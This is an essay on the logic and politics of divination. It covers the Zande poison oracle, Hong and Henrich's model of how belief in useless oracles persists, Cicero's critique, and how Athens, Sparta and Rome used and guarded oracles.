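The Shona of Zimbabwe had a procedure that could have been a much harder test. After a death, a headman might collect a token, such as a string of beads, from every woman in his village and send them all to a diviner, who returned only the token of the woman he found guilty. She could sometimes demand a second diviner. If the second diviner had to choose from twenty tokens without knowing the first verdict, he would have a one in twenty chance of confirming it by luck.

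### The Zande double test

The Azande poison oracle included a second test to check the first. In an adultery case described by Evans-Pritchard, the questioner tells the poison to kill a fowl if the accused man is guilty and to spare it if he is innocent. If the fowl dies, the questioner says that the oracle has declared the man guilty, and tells it to spare a second fowl if this is true. The guilty verdict stands if the second fowl survives. If the first fowl lives, the second must die to confirm that the man is innocent. There is no valid verdict if both die or both live.

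Hong admires the double test, and it does prevent convictions when a batch of poison is strong enough to kill every bird. If one fowl were enough, everybody tested with that batch would be convicted.

Suppose each fowl dies with probability *p*, regardless of anyone's guilt or the other fowl's fate. A valid "guilty" verdict requires a death followed by a survival, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). A valid "innocent" verdict requires a survival followed by a death, which has the same probability. The probability of a valid pair is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a valid pair is equally likely to mean "guilty" or "innocent", whatever the strength of the poison.

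| Chance that a fowl dies | "Guilty" if one fowl were enough | Valid "guilty" from two fowls | Valid "innocent" from two fowls | No valid verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 9% | 82% |

In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann recommended the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin. You toss it twice, ignore the result if both tosses match, and otherwise use the first toss. The Azande had in effect found a way to turn unreliable poison into a fair coin. But the result of a fair coin toss is unrelated to whether a man has committed adultery. If one in ten of the accused men is guilty, then on average one in ten of those the test convicts will be guilty too.

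The calculation also assumes that both fowls are equally likely to die, so the test protects much better against bad poison than against a dishonest operator. If an operator gave the first fowl a larger dose, so that it died 80 per cent of the time and the second only 40 per cent, the chance of a valid "guilty" would be 48 per cent (0.8 × 0.6) and the chance of a valid "innocent" 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4).

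A simple experiment would have been to give the poison to some fowls without asking it a question, to see whether it would still kill. When Evans-Pritchard raised this idea, the Azande did not know what would happen and weren't interested. They thought only a European would waste good poison that way. He ran his own household by the oracle's verdicts while he lived there, and said this was as satisfactory as any other way he knew of managing his affairs.

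### How a useless oracle can look reliable

None of these checks can make a random result informative, so people who care about accuracy should eventually notice that their oracle is no more accurate than chance. Hong and Henrich built a mathematical model to work out why they might not.

The model represents a person's belief about how often a method works as a beta distribution, which is a curve over possible success rates from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α, the amount of evidence in the method's favour, and β, the amount against it. The average of the curve is α/(α + β), so a woman with α = 6 and β = 2 expects the method to work 75 per cent of the time. Under the textbook updating rule, each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. The more evidence she already has, the less a new case changes her estimate.

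To decide whether to consult a diviner, she draws a value *p* from her curve and goes ahead if *p* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit if the method works and *c* is the cost. Hong and Henrich simulated populations of such people to find out when average belief would settle above the true success rate, *r*. Each generation learns first from the previous generation's decisions and their outcomes, then from its own experience.

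Strong prior belief can have this effect on its own. In one set of runs, the method worked 10 per cent of the time. When people started with little belief in it (α = 1), average belief settled at 11 per cent. With α = 10 it settled at 22 per cent, and with α = 20 at 34 per cent. The error persists because every generation starts from the same prior and has only limited evidence to set against it.

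Belief also rises if people don't report failures. Clients may forget them, diviners advertise their successes, and where everyone relies on divination it may seem improper to mention that it went wrong. An oracle that answers 100 yes-or-no questions at random might get 50 right. If people retell all 50 successes but only ten of the 50 failures, a newcomer hears 60 stories, and the oracle appears to be 83 per cent accurate. More generally, if the true success rate is *r* and people leave out a fraction θ of the failures, the apparent success rate is *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − θ)). In this example *r* is 0.5 and θ is 0.8.

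Chinese historical texts provide some evidence of how large this bias can be. Hong and a colleague searched them, from oracle bones to local gazetteers, for predictions of an unborn child's sex. About 90 per cent were recorded as correct, although guessing would give about 50. If nobody invented any successes, which is a generous assumption, writers must have recorded only about one failure in nine.

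The remaining source of error is inferring people's beliefs from their actions. Suppose a consultation costs one goat and a cure would be worth ten. It then makes sense to consult any diviner with more than a 10 per cent chance of success. A neighbour who sees a sick man hand over his goat can't tell whether the man thinks the diviner is right 15 per cent of the time or 90. If the neighbour assumes the man is confident, he comes to believe in the diviner more himself and is more likely to pay when he is ill. Others who see him pay may then make the same inference.

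This last effect looks fairly small in the simulations. With a true success rate of 10 per cent and no other bias, average belief was about 9 per cent when the benefit was five times the cost, 14.5 per cent at ten times and 13.6 per cent at twenty times. The effect can also reverse, because when few people think a consultation is worth paying for, the next generation takes their inaction as evidence against it.

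Hong and Henrich's simulations are not fitted to any real population, so they show only that these biases could sustain a useless method. Their survey data are consistent with the model. They asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, and the average answer was 64 per cent. Most people gave a figure above 50, while 9 per cent said they never work. But the question covered healing rituals as well as divination, and the results don't distinguish between the three biases.

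The model also assumes that people do not ask whether a method does better than chance, and this may matter as much as any of the biases. If 80 per cent of patients would recover anyway, a useless diagnosis followed by a useless sacrifice will seem to work 80 per cent of the time, even if everyone remembers every case and reports it honestly. Hong found that many Nuosu, a Yi group, rate a diviner who predicts a baby's sex correctly half the time as mediocre to good. They have the success rate right but don't compare it with the success rate of guessing.

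### How people explained failures

Azande could see when an oracle's verdict turned out to be wrong, and according to Evans-Pritchard they had many ways to explain it. Somebody might have gathered the wrong variety of poison, kept it too long, or broken a taboo. The ghosts might be angry, or a sorcerer might have interfered. Evans-Pritchard called these explanations "secondary elaborations". They drew on things Azande already believed, so a failed oracle could count as further evidence of sorcery.

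More often, Hong thinks, people blame the diviner. *Ghost, Divination, and Magic among the Nuosu* describes a ritual in which a shaman chases a ghost back to its grave, followed by a crowd of local people, most of whom know where the grave is. One man had noticed that certain shamans carefully watched where the crowd was looking and walked that way. A suspicion like this can ruin one shaman's reputation without threatening the belief that others can really see ghosts.

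It is sometimes rational to make excuses for a theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's physics predicted, astronomers kept the physics and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They could work out where to look for that planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. It is much harder to check whether an angry ghost made an oracle fail.

Hong, following the psychologist Samuel Gershman, adds that an excuse can absorb most of the blame for a failure, but the main belief should still weaken a little. A man who is 95 per cent sure that the poison oracle is sound might expect a sound oracle to be wrong one time in five, for reasons such as stale poison, and a worthless one to be wrong half the time. A single failure multiplies his odds by 0.2/0.5, which takes them from 19 to 1 down to 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. A success multiplies them by 0.8/0.5. If the oracle is in fact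 worthless and he keeps an honest count, successes and failures will roughly balance, and each pair of one success and one failure will multiply his odds by 0.64. After seven pairs, or 14 consultations, he should think that the oracle is probably worthless.

So moderate excuses delay the loss of belief but don't prevent it. Forgetting failures preserves belief much more effectively. If the same man hears about every success but only one failure in five, he will hear of five successes and one failure from ten consultations, and his odds that the oracle is sound will more than quadruple. If he thinks witches are so active that even a sound oracle is wrong half the time, no record of hits and misses can change his mind, because he would expect the same record from a worthless oracle.

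Hong says the evidence is mixed on whether real believers lose faith in this way. The Millerites, American Christians who expected the world to end on a specific date in 1844, lost many members when it didn't. Others reinterpreted the prophecy, and some of them later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Most diviners never make a prediction that so many people will check on the same day.

Hong and Henrich suspect that a society can rarely give up divination without outside influence. They connect its decline in China and Japan with the arrival of Western science in the nineteenth century, which brought impressive results and a different view of what can cause what. Many of the villagers they met prefer modern medicine because it visibly works and because a doctor with a scanner can see what is wrong. But better technology can't be the whole explanation. Hong cites the historian Keith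 Thomas, who found that magical beliefs declined before people had the technology to solve the problems they had used magic for. And in Taiwan, which has plenty of technology, officials joined a public ritual in 2021 to ask the sea goddess Mazu for rain.

### Cicero's objections

Educated Romans could read most of the case against divination in the second book of Cicero's *On Divination*. His brother Quintus has asked for divination to be judged by its results, and Cicero agrees. He asks how many of the diviners' predictions come true, and why the ones that do should be credited to anything but luck. He says dreams sometimes come true just as a man who throws javelins all day sometimes hits the target.

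Cicero is also unconvinced by repeated sacrifices. If one animal's entrails are threatening and the next animal's are excellent, he asks whether the gods have changed their minds. Greeks who repeated a sacrifice hoped that circumstances had changed, but that doesn't explain why the same question gets two answers within an hour. Cicero explains the difference more simply, by pointing out that entrails vary from animal to animal.

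Cicero also understood selective reporting. A speaker in another of his dialogues, *On the Nature of the Gods*, tells how the atheist Diagoras visited the island of Samothrace, where a friend showed him the many pictures that people had dedicated after praying in a storm and surviving. Diagoras pointed out that nobody had put up pictures of the people who drowned. In Hong and Henrich's terms, θ was 1, and prayer appeared to work every time.

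Cicero also asks what subject divination covers, since a sick man calls a doctor and every other subject already has someone who knows it better than a diviner. He illustrates this with Hannibal, who in exile advised King Prusias of Bithynia to fight a battle. When the king said the entrails were unfavorable, Hannibal asked whether he would rather trust a bit of veal than an experienced general.

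Another of Cicero's arguments is weaker. He says that nobody can foresee chance events, and that foreseeing fated ones is useless because nobody can avoid them. But someone who can't stop the rain can still use a forecast to decide to take a cloak. Besides, people at Delphi usually asked whether it would be better to do something, which assumes that they still had a choice.

Despite his conclusion, Cicero argues in the same book that the state should keep its augury and its liver-readers, because they were politically useful and ordinary people respected them. He himself belonged to the college of augurs, the priests in charge of reading the birds.

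## Why an oracle's verdict gave a decision authority

Cicero thought reading entrails was politically useful, and Xenophon knew how easily that usefulness could fail. When his hungry army was kept in its camp on the Black Sea coast because the livers of sacrificed animals repeatedly showed bad signs, some soldiers said he had talked the seer into finding them because he wanted to found a city there. Their suspicion was reasonable, since by his own account he had considered founding one on that coast a little earlier.

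Xenophon had a herald announce that anyone could attend the next day's sacrifice, and that any seer in the army should come and inspect the animals. A large crowd watched as three sacrifices in a row were unfavorable for leaving. The men were still angry, but they stayed. Xenophon had let them see that the answer didn't come from him, without giving them any argument against marching.

### How a verdict escapes suspicion

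Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, builds a general theory on this kind of demonstration. The theory starts from people's habit of asking what a speaker stands to gain. This habit is part of what psychologists call "epistemic vigilance", the mental processes by which people evaluate what others tell them. Mercier and Boyer, in *Truth-making institutions*, use the same idea to explain oaths, ordeals, judicial torture and trial by jury, all of which societies have used to settle on an official version of events.

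Boyer, in *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, describes a typical problem in the Central African village where he did fieldwork. A man has felt exhausted for a long time, and a married woman has had several miscarriages. Both have seen doctors, and everyone accepts that something is wrong with their bodies. The villagers want to know why these two people were afflicted at this moment, and they suspect witchcraft. But any neighbour who names a witch has relatives and old quarrels, so the others will wonder why he chose that name.

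The second step in Boyer's theory is ostensive detachment, his term for visibly showing that the diviner is not the author of the verdict. If the diviner throws pebbles and reads the pattern, he reports a result instead of giving an opinion, and his listeners are less inclined to look for a motive behind the verdict. Boyer thinks this is enough to make a diviner's verdict more persuasive than most other statements.

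The last step explains why groups rely on divination for decisions that will hurt someone. A villager who accepts a neighbour's accusation takes the neighbour's side, but he can accept the same accusation from the pebbles without conceding anything to anybody. Most of the village wants the matter closed, and the verdict gives them a version of events that they can all easily adopt. Boyer says "almost all" participants benefit in this way, though the person accused obviously does not.

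The linguist John Du Bois argued in *Meaning without intention* (1987) that words can have meaning and force for their hearers even when no speaker intends them, and that diviners' procedures exclude an intending speaker. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, a speaker means something when he intends his listeners to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. Ifá is hard to fit into this account because the palm nuts determine the figure, its verses are older than the diviner, and no human composed them to tell this client anything. A believer would reply that a god intended the message, but a user of the I Ching need not suppose that anyone did, and Hong notes that Boyer's theory doesn't require a hidden agent either.

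Diviners achieve detachment in different ways and to different degrees. Matthews writes that the fixed rules of China's six lines prediction make both the result and its interpretation seem to come from somewhere other than the diviner. He thinks this probably helps the method flourish even though the authorities classify it as superstition. According to a post on the anthropology blog Campanthropology, fellow diviners can also criticise someone who performs the procedure incorrectly, which gives the diviner a reason to be careful and clients a reason to trust the result. The Chagga-Rombo of Kilimanjaro prefer diviners from other villages, who have heard less of the local gossip and have less at stake in it.

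The Pythia at Delphi gave her answers without drawing pebbles, so her listeners had to accept that a god was speaking through her. Greeks told several stories about people who had bribed her.

Detachment has a serious weakness as a reason for belief, because it removes bias without adding knowledge. Suppose the villagers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain woman caused the illness. A spiteful neighbour would accuse her nine times in ten if she were guilty and six times in ten if she were innocent. His accusation is one and a half times as likely if she is guilty, so it should raise their estimate to about 14 per cent. A poisoned fowl has no spite, but its death is weaker evidence than the neighbour's accusation. If the death is unrelated to guilt, as in the Zande test, it should leave the estimate at 10 per cent.

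Boyer can reply that he set out to explain what persuades people, whether or not it should, but detachment can't fully explain that either. A tossed coin is as detached as a poisoned fowl, and few people would toss a coin to decide who had bewitched a child. According to a post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and computing, Du Bois extended his comparison to the chemical reactions in scientific experiments. The comparison is good because a chemist holding litmus paper also reports a result that she didn't author. But litmus changes colour because of the acid, and people who trusted the fowl must have thought that it, too, responded to the facts.

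### Agreeing on one answer and escaping the blame

A verdict can lead people to act together even if they don't think it is true. Suppose two factions disagree about where to move their village. Each values its own plan at 10, its rival's at 6, and a split village at 0. If each faction thinks the other is equally likely to insist or give way, insisting is worth 5 on average (half of 10) and giving way is worth 3 (half of 6), so both insist and the village splits.

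A diviner then announces in public that the village should move. The faction that wanted to stay thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the others will now insist on moving. Holding out is worth 2 (0.2 × 10) and going along is worth 4.8 (0.8 × 6), so the faction goes along. It would do so whenever it put that chance above 62.5 per cent. No one in the faction has to believe the diviner, as long as they expect the other side to stick to what he said.

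In the same example, the woman accused of witchcraft gains nothing by accepting the verdict, unlike the others. If the village unites against her, she loses her home or worse, so a quarrel would be better for her than agreement. The others can enforce the verdict only because they outnumber her.

In a 1963 article that Hong discusses, the sociologist George Park drew attention to blame, using the example of a man choosing where to build a house. The choice determines whether he stays with his kin or leaves them, and resentful relatives can take his leaving as a personal rejection. If a diviner selects the site, the move has what Park called a "legitimating sanction", and the man can leave without having rejected anybody.

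Omar Khayyam Moore made a similar point about Naskapi hunters, who decided where to go by following the marks on a burnt shoulder blade. He wrote that the decision was not "a purely personal choice". If the hunt failed, nobody was held responsible for choosing the wrong place. Boyer thinks modern politicians want the same protection when they claim to be "following the science".

Credibility, coordination and relief from blame often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A woman who privately asks a diviner where her lost goat is wants an answer she can believe, and has nobody to coordinate with. The football captains who toss a coin coordinate without learning anything. A man who secretly thinks his diviner is a fraud may still be glad to tell his family that the diviner chose the house site, so that they don't blame him for it.

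The protection from blame also has limits, because diviners can be blamed when a decision turns out badly. In 413 BCE the Athenians learned that they had lost their whole expedition to Sicily. Thucydides says they were furious with the politicians who had promoted it, as if they had not voted for it themselves, and with the oracle-collectors and seers who had encouraged them to expect success. Divination had relieved the voters of blame, at least in their own eyes.

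### Two jars for Apollo

The Athenians designed the consultation about the two sealed jars carefully enough that we can follow what each precaution achieved. It concerned a tract of land sacred to Demeter and her daughter, on the border between Eleusis, in Athenian territory, and the neighbouring city of Megara. Athens had quarrelled with Megara over the land's cultivation for at least eighty years. In 352/1 BCE (the Athenian year began in summer), when people were farming some of it, the assembly passed a decree about what to do. Most of the text survives on a stone from Eleusis.

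Under the decree, the assembly was to elect fifteen men to settle the disputed boundaries. They would hear the arguments and swear to decide without favour or enmity. The assembly asked Apollo to choose between two uses of the land. The official in charge of religious affairs could lease out the cultivated part and spend the rent on a portico and repairs at the goddesses' sanctuary, or that part could be left unploughed for the goddesses.

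| What the decree required | What it prevented |
|---|---|
| The council's secretary writes the options on two matching sheets of tin | Anyone telling the sheets apart from the outside |
| In front of the assembly, the chairman rolls up the sheets, ties them with wool and puts them in a bronze jar | A secret substitution |
| He shakes the jar, then puts the first sheet he draws into a gold jar and the second into a silver one | Anyone choosing, or knowing, which option goes into which jar |
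| An official closes both jars with the public seal, and any citizen may add his own | Tampering by the officials themselves |
| The jars go up to the Acropolis while three elected envoys go to Delphi | The envoys or the staff at Delphi looking inside |
| The envoys ask whether Athens should follow the writing in the gold jar or the silver one | The Pythia or a priest favouring one of the policies |
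| After the envoys return, officials open the jars and have the oracle and both sheets read to the assembly | Anyone misreporting what the answer meant |

The envoys could still have lied and said "silver" when the Pythia had said "gold", but they didn't know which policy the lie would help. Bribing the Pythia would have been useless for the same reason. Even if she always chose gold, each policy had an even chance of being in the gold jar. Only the chairman could easily have cheated, if he was good at sleight of hand, but he was working in front of a crowd.

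The Athenians could have made an impartial choice by drawing one sheet from the bronze jar themselves, just as they already chose most of their officials by lot. They paid three men to travel to Delphi instead, so they must have wanted something more. Delphi could also supply Apollo's knowledge. To answer, he had to know what was inside a sealed jar in Athens, which is the same power that Croesus tested with his tortoise.

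The assembly set the options, so Apollo could not tell the Athenians to lease half the land, compensate the farmers or make peace with Megara. Both options honoured the goddesses, one with a portico and the other with untouched land, so he could not choose something impious. He was free to choose either, and no politician could know in advance which policy Apollo would support.

According to Philochorus, an Athenian historian writing in the next century, Apollo replied that it was better to leave the land unploughed. In 350/49 the Athenians marched on Megara and marked out the boundaries. Citizens who had wanted the rent for the sanctuary had lost to the god's verdict rather than to their opponents.

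### Ten tribes and a city in Libya

Apollo had far less to decide when Cleisthenes reformed the Athenian constitution in 508/7 BCE. Cleisthenes replaced the four old tribes with ten new ones, each combining people from the city, the coast and the interior. Citizens fought in the army and sat on the council by tribe, so the reform cut across many local loyalties. According to *The Constitution of the Athenians*, which Aristotle or one of his pupils wrote in the later fourth century, the tribes were named after ten founding heroes, whom the Pythia chose from a hundred names the Athenians submitted.

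Whichever ten heroes Apollo chose from the hundred names, Cleisthenes would have had the same ten tribes, council and army. Apollo could decide whose names the tribes would carry but could not reject the reform. Leaving the choice to him was still useful, because communities had favourite heroes and a politician who ranked them would have made enemies. Once Apollo had chosen, each tribe had a patron the god had picked, and anyone who wanted to abolish the tribes would have had to dismiss the heroes as well.

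The story is plausible, but it comes from a work written nearly two centuries later. Herodotus, who was much closer in time, says that Cleisthenes found the names and doesn't mention Delphi. The two accounts are compatible if Cleisthenes drew up the list, but Herodotus was fond of oracles, so it is a little surprising that he left this one out.

The Athenians also used Apollo's authority to reach people who had no vote in Athens. One decree set farmers' offerings to the goddesses at Eleusis at one part in 600 of their barley and one in 1,200 of their wheat, citing "tradition and the oracle from Delphi". *State and Religion in Athenian Inscriptions* dates the decree to about 435 BCE at the latest. Athens could compel its own citizens and its allies to contribute. The decree also invited all the other Greek cities, which might follow Apollo's oracle even though they had no reason to obey an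 Athenian vote.

According to the story of Battus, Apollo made a much heavier demand in about 630 BCE, when the Pythia ordered the founding of Cyrene in Libya. In the version Herodotus heard from the island of Thera, the islanders at first ignored the command because they did not know where Libya was. After seven years without rain, they decided to send men from all seven districts, drawing lots between brothers to choose who went. When the settlers tried to come home, the people on shore threw things at them and refused to let them land.

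If this is roughly true, an emigrant who resented leaving could be told that Apollo had ordered the colony and the lot had chosen him, so nobody on Thera had decided to get rid of him or preferred his brother. But those who wrote down the settlers' terms didn't expect the oracle to persuade everyone, because an inscription from Cyrene, presented as the original agreement and also beginning from Apollo's command, sets the penalty for refusing to sail as death and confiscation of property.

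There are good reasons to doubt the details. The inscription dates from the fourth century, some three hundred years after the event, and includes the agreement to support a claim by people from Thera to citizenship in Cyrene. Herodotus's informants in Thera and Cyrene disagreed about how Battus became the leader, and Battus's descendants, who ruled Cyrene for about two centuries, had an obvious interest in saying that a god had appointed him. The historian Robin Osborne has argued that many early Greek settlements began as private ventures that later generations remembered as official foundations.

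By Herodotus's time at least, Greeks expected a proper colony to have Apollo's approval. Herodotus remarks that the Spartan prince Dorieus set off to found a city without asking Delphi which land to settle. Local people and the Carthaginians drove him out of Libya within about two years. Because Greeks expected Apollo's approval, even an oracle that later citizens invented could strengthen a founder's position. Such an oracle played no part in the decision to found the city, but gave it authority once it existed.

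### Did oracles decide or ratify?

Many historians think that Greek oracles mostly ratified decisions already made. Bowden quotes the archaeologist Catherine Morgan, who wrote in 1990 that oracles sanctioned decisions based on the "accumulated wisdom of community leaders". She argues that consulting an oracle kept leaders from seeming to act on their own initiative, because the god might, at least in theory, oppose them. She also adopts Robert Parker's point that a city that asks for a sign has accepted an obligation to follow it, so a requested sign carries more weight than an unrequested one. But she thinks success still depended on the policy people had worked out beforehand.

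This view takes Greek religion more seriously than the older theory that consultations were a charade in which priests manipulated the answers. Bowden objects that it still gives the gods no role. If Morgan is right, divination only gave a community another way to reach the decision it would have reached anyway.

Bowden argues that cities consulted the gods about epidemics, harvests and the fortunes of war because human reasoning could not explain them. A city that asked how to end a plague could not check the answer independently, so it had to trust it. To stay on good terms with the gods, a city might then have to harm its own interests. Bowden compares this to the Jewish fighters who, according to the historian Josephus, put themselves at a great disadvantage against Rome by observing the Sabbath.

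Bowden also thinks the surviving evidence makes Athens look more secular than it was. Historians learn about Athenian politics largely from Thucydides and from speeches, which preserve the disputes that people settled by argument. But when the orator Aeschines described the assembly's business in 345 BCE, he said sacred matters came first on the agenda. Bowden's caution about the sources is fair, although sacred matters may have come first because they were routine.

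A useful test is whether the answer could have gone against the people who asked, and whether they would then have acted on it. The consultation about the sacred land easily meets the first condition, because nobody could steer the answer. Athens had committed itself by decree to following the answer, and Philochorus's report suggests that it did. The consultation about the tribes fails the test, since no answer could have hurt Cleisthenes. Nobody can apply the test to Cyrene without knowing how much of the story is true.

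Greek armies provide the hardest cases for Morgan's view. If sacrifices only sanctioned what a general had already decided, favourable signs should have appeared when he needed them. At Plataea, Spartans died under Persian arrows while waiting for those signs. Some modern historians suggest that the commander was waiting for the best moment to attack and used the omens to hold his men back. This possibility weakens Plataea as evidence against Morgan.

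The same explanation doesn't work for Xenophon's army, which gained nothing by sitting still and running out of food. Obedience to the omens did have a limit, since one of the generals, Neon, lost patience and led about two thousand men out to forage without good omens. Enemy cavalry killed some five hundred of them. Xenophon obviously liked the moral of this story and had to defend his own conduct. But he was writing for Greeks who had served in armies and knew how such sacrifices went, so he must have expected them to believe that thousands of hungry men would stay in camp because of the omens in an animal's liver.

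Athens doesn't seem to have regularly used Delphi to win consent for its decisions. Historians accept as genuine only 14 surviving responses to the city from the period between the Persian Wars and the death of Alexander in 323 BCE, fewer than one a decade. The record is incomplete, but if the Athenians had sought divine approval for each of the many wars they fought and controversial laws they passed in those years, more evidence should remain.

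Bowden is probably right about questions that concerned the gods' property and worship. A believer had good reason to think Apollo knew more about Demeter's land than the assembly did. Morgan's account works better for political reforms, where leaders had a plan and could choose which part of it to submit. Even then, Apollo's approval would have carried little authority if he could never refuse. Cleisthenes could benefit from asking a safe question partly because other people had asked Apollo questions that risked an unwelcome answer.

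### Why somebody has to believe

Hong argues that divination's other uses depend on belief in its accuracy. His example is the Yongzheng Emperor, who ruled China from 1722 to 1735 and was accused of usurping the throne. When the usually muddy Yellow River ran clear, the emperor announced that his dead father was showing his approval. Hong quotes the historian Mark Elvin, who says that what the emperor himself thought of this claim remains a mystery. But the emperor must have expected many people to accept it, because he would have risked mockery if no one could be convinced.

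The football captains agreed beforehand to accept the coin toss, and neither of them thinks there is a correct answer, so their case is only an apparent counterexample. The Athenians thought there was a correct answer about Demeter's land, so if they had tossed a coin and a plague had followed, any citizen could have said that a coin toss couldn't show what Demeter wanted. The other Greek cities had not agreed in advance on a procedure for deciding how much grain to send to Eleusis. Apollo's word could give them a reason to send it only if they thought he knew something.

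Not everyone has to believe in the oracle, however. Suppose that 40 people in an assembly of 100 believe it and will follow its verdict whatever the others do. Another 30 think it is nonsense but don't want to split the city, so they will go along if they expect at least 40 others to do so. The last 30, also sceptics, will go along only if they expect at least 70 others to. The 40 believers bring in the first group of sceptics, which makes 70, and that brings in the rest. All 100 accept the verdict, although only 40 believe the oracle.

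If the number of believers falls to 35, too few people take part for the first group of sceptics to join, so the second group stays out too. Support drops from 100 to 35 because five people changed their minds. If there are no believers, there is no support, because nobody is willing to go first.

Sceptics respond to how many people they think believe in an oracle. It could therefore keep its authority for a while after everyone had privately stopped believing, as long as each person thought the others still believed. A few people can end that authority by saying openly that they don't believe. Cicero, himself an augur, risked this when he published his case against divination.

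## How states controlled oracles and limited their power

An oracle can also lose its authority if people discover that someone has been bribing it for answers. The Greeks told several such stories about Delphi, which make sense only if people normally obeyed the oracle.

### Buying the Pythia

The family of Pisistratus ruled Athens until 510 BCE as tyrants, men who held sole power without legal title. The Alcmaeonids, a rival noble family in exile, had tried and failed to return by force. According to the Athenian version in Herodotus, they settled at Delphi and bribed the Pythia to tell every Spartan who came, on private or public business, to free Athens. The Spartans were close friends of the tyrants, but after hearing the command repeatedly they sent an army, because they put the god's will above the will of men. The tyrants' Thessalian cavalry defeated that army, but the Spartan king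 Cleomenes then led a larger force that drove the tyrants out.

There may have been no bribe. Herodotus also says that the Alcmaeonids held the contract to rebuild Apollo's temple and gave it a marble front when they had promised only ordinary stone, so the Delphians had reason to be grateful to them.

The Spartans couldn't see how the Pythia reached her answer, but they could have noticed that she gave the same one whatever they asked. A farmer asking about his land and a king asking about a war should not get the same reply. They could also have had a friend from another city ask a question for them, since the bribe covered only Spartans. Thucydides reports a similar charge against Pleistoanax, a Spartan king in exile. His enemies said that he and his brother had bribed the priestess to keep telling Spartan delegations to bring him home, or else they would "plough with a silver plough-share",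 which an ancient commentator explains as a warning that food would become very expensive. Sparta recalled him in the twentieth year of his exile. His enemies' accusation is weak evidence that he paid anyone, but they evidently expected other Spartans to find it believable.

When the Spartans learned what the Alcmaeonids had done, they told their allies that "lying divinations" had misled them, and proposed to restore the tyrant Hippias. Herodotus adds that they were acting partly on other oracles, which predicted that Athens would do them great harm. Cleomenes had found these in a temple on the Acropolis, where Hippias's family had left them. The Spartans blamed the Alcmaeonids for the fraud but still believed in prophecy, and they trusted this collection even though it came from the Alcmaeonids' political rivals. Their allies refused to help, and the plan collapsed.

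Written oracles were especially easy to tamper with. Bowden notes that cities kept some collections while others circulated in private hands, and that people could cite either kind in a political debate. Herodotus tells of Onomacritus, who edited oracles at the tyrants' court until a rival caught him adding a forged verse to a famous collection. The tyrants' family banished him but later reconciled with him, and he went with them to the Persian king Xerxes, where he recited oracles to encourage an invasion of Greece. He no longer needed to forge verses, because it was enough to leave out any that foretold disaster for Persia.

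In about 491 BCE, Cleomenes got a false answer from the Pythia Perialla about the other Spartan king, Demaratus, whose claim to the throne depended on being the son of King Ariston. Cleomenes first arranged for the Spartans to ask Delphi whether Ariston was Demaratus's father, and then, through Cobon, had Perialla say that he was not. The question suited Cleomenes well because nobody in Sparta could prove the answer wrong.

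Herodotus says that once the story came out, Cobon went into exile and Perialla lost her post. Delphi evidently treated a bought answer as a scandal. But Demaratus never got his throne back, and his replacement stayed king.

Other people tried to bribe oracles and failed. *Understanding Delphi through Tibet* lists the alleged case of Lysander, a Spartan general who wanted to open the kingship to men like himself. According to Diodorus, he offered money at Delphi, Dodona and the oracle of Ammon in Libya, and all three refused. Ammon's priests sent envoys to Sparta to accuse him. Most refused bribes, and any successful ones that stayed secret, would have left no record, so we can't tell from these few stories how common bribery was.

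The orator Demosthenes, who led the resistance to Philip of Macedon, said that the Pythia had gone over to Philip, a broader charge that didn't depend on a bribe. Philip had won a war over Delphi in 346 BCE and gained votes on the council that oversaw the sanctuary. A few years later, as he threatened Athens, some worshippers died during the Mysteries at Eleusis. An ancient commentator says a shark took them while they were bathing in the sea. Ameiniades urged the Athenians to ask Delphi what to do, and Demosthenes made the charge while arguing against this.

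Demosthenes' enemy Aeschines reported the remark in *Against Ctesiphon*, a speech of 330 BCE, to make Demosthenes look godless. That would have been pointless if the jurors already thought Delphi was corrupt. Plutarch's *Life of Demosthenes* adds that Demosthenes reminded the Athenians of Pericles, who had treated oracles as excuses for cowardice and followed reason. The Athenians fought Philip at Chaeronea in 338 BCE and lost.

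Demosthenes used oracles when they suited him. In *On the False Embassy*, a speech of 343 BCE, he told a jury that an oracle required them to punish Philip's friends in Athens. He appealed to Zeus and Dione, the gods of Dodona, and then offered to prove the same point "by mere human reasoning". His suspicion of Delphi was reasonable, since Philip had influence there that could have affected the Pythia without anyone paying her. But Dodona was in the kingdom of Philip's in-laws, so he should have suspected it as well.

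### Rome's locked books

Rome dealt with outside influence by owning its most important oracle, the Sibylline books, whose verses were in Greek. In the legend Gellius retells, an old woman offered the books to King Tarquin. She burned three when he laughed at her price and three more when he laughed again. He then paid the full price for the last three.

The Roman state kept the Sibylline Books in a stone chest under the temple of Jupiter on the Capitoline hill. They burned with the temple in 83 BCE, and the Romans gathered replacements from other places, according to EBSCO's *Sibylline Books*, a summary based partly on the Greek historian Dionysius. In a story Dionysius tells, King Tarquin suspected one of the first keepers of betraying his trust and had him sewn into a leather sack and thrown into the sea, the punishment for killing a parent.

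Only the Senate could order a consultation of the Sibylline Books. It usually did so after a plague, a military disaster or a prodigy (a strange event that might show a god's anger). A board of priests, which grew from two men to ten and finally to fifteen, then read the books in private and reported what it found. The Senate decided whether to publish the answer and what to do about it. Citizens had no official way to put forward their own interpretations of what the Sibyl had said.

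The answers were mostly about worship. In about 399 BCE, during a plague with no known cause or cure, the board prescribed a banquet for the gods, the first of its kind in Rome. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* (translated by Canon Roberts in 1912) describes six gods honored on three richly covered couches for eight days, while households all over the city left their doors open. A mistaken answer of this kind would waste some food and time, but it would not cause Rome to lose a war.

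In 56 BCE, however, a verse from the books obstructed a military command. Ptolemy XII of Egypt had lost his throne and wanted a Roman army to restore it, and several politicians hoped to lead that army. After lightning struck a statue of Jupiter, the priests found the verse, which told the Romans to befriend a king of Egypt who asked for help, but not to help him "with a multitude". A tribune, Gaius Cato, feared that the Senate would suppress the verse, so he made the priests read a Latin version to the people without the Senate's permission. The senators argued for weeks and never agreed on a commander. Cicero wrote to a friend that they were using religion as a pretext, out of ill will towards the king. Yet none of their proposals involved rejecting the verse.

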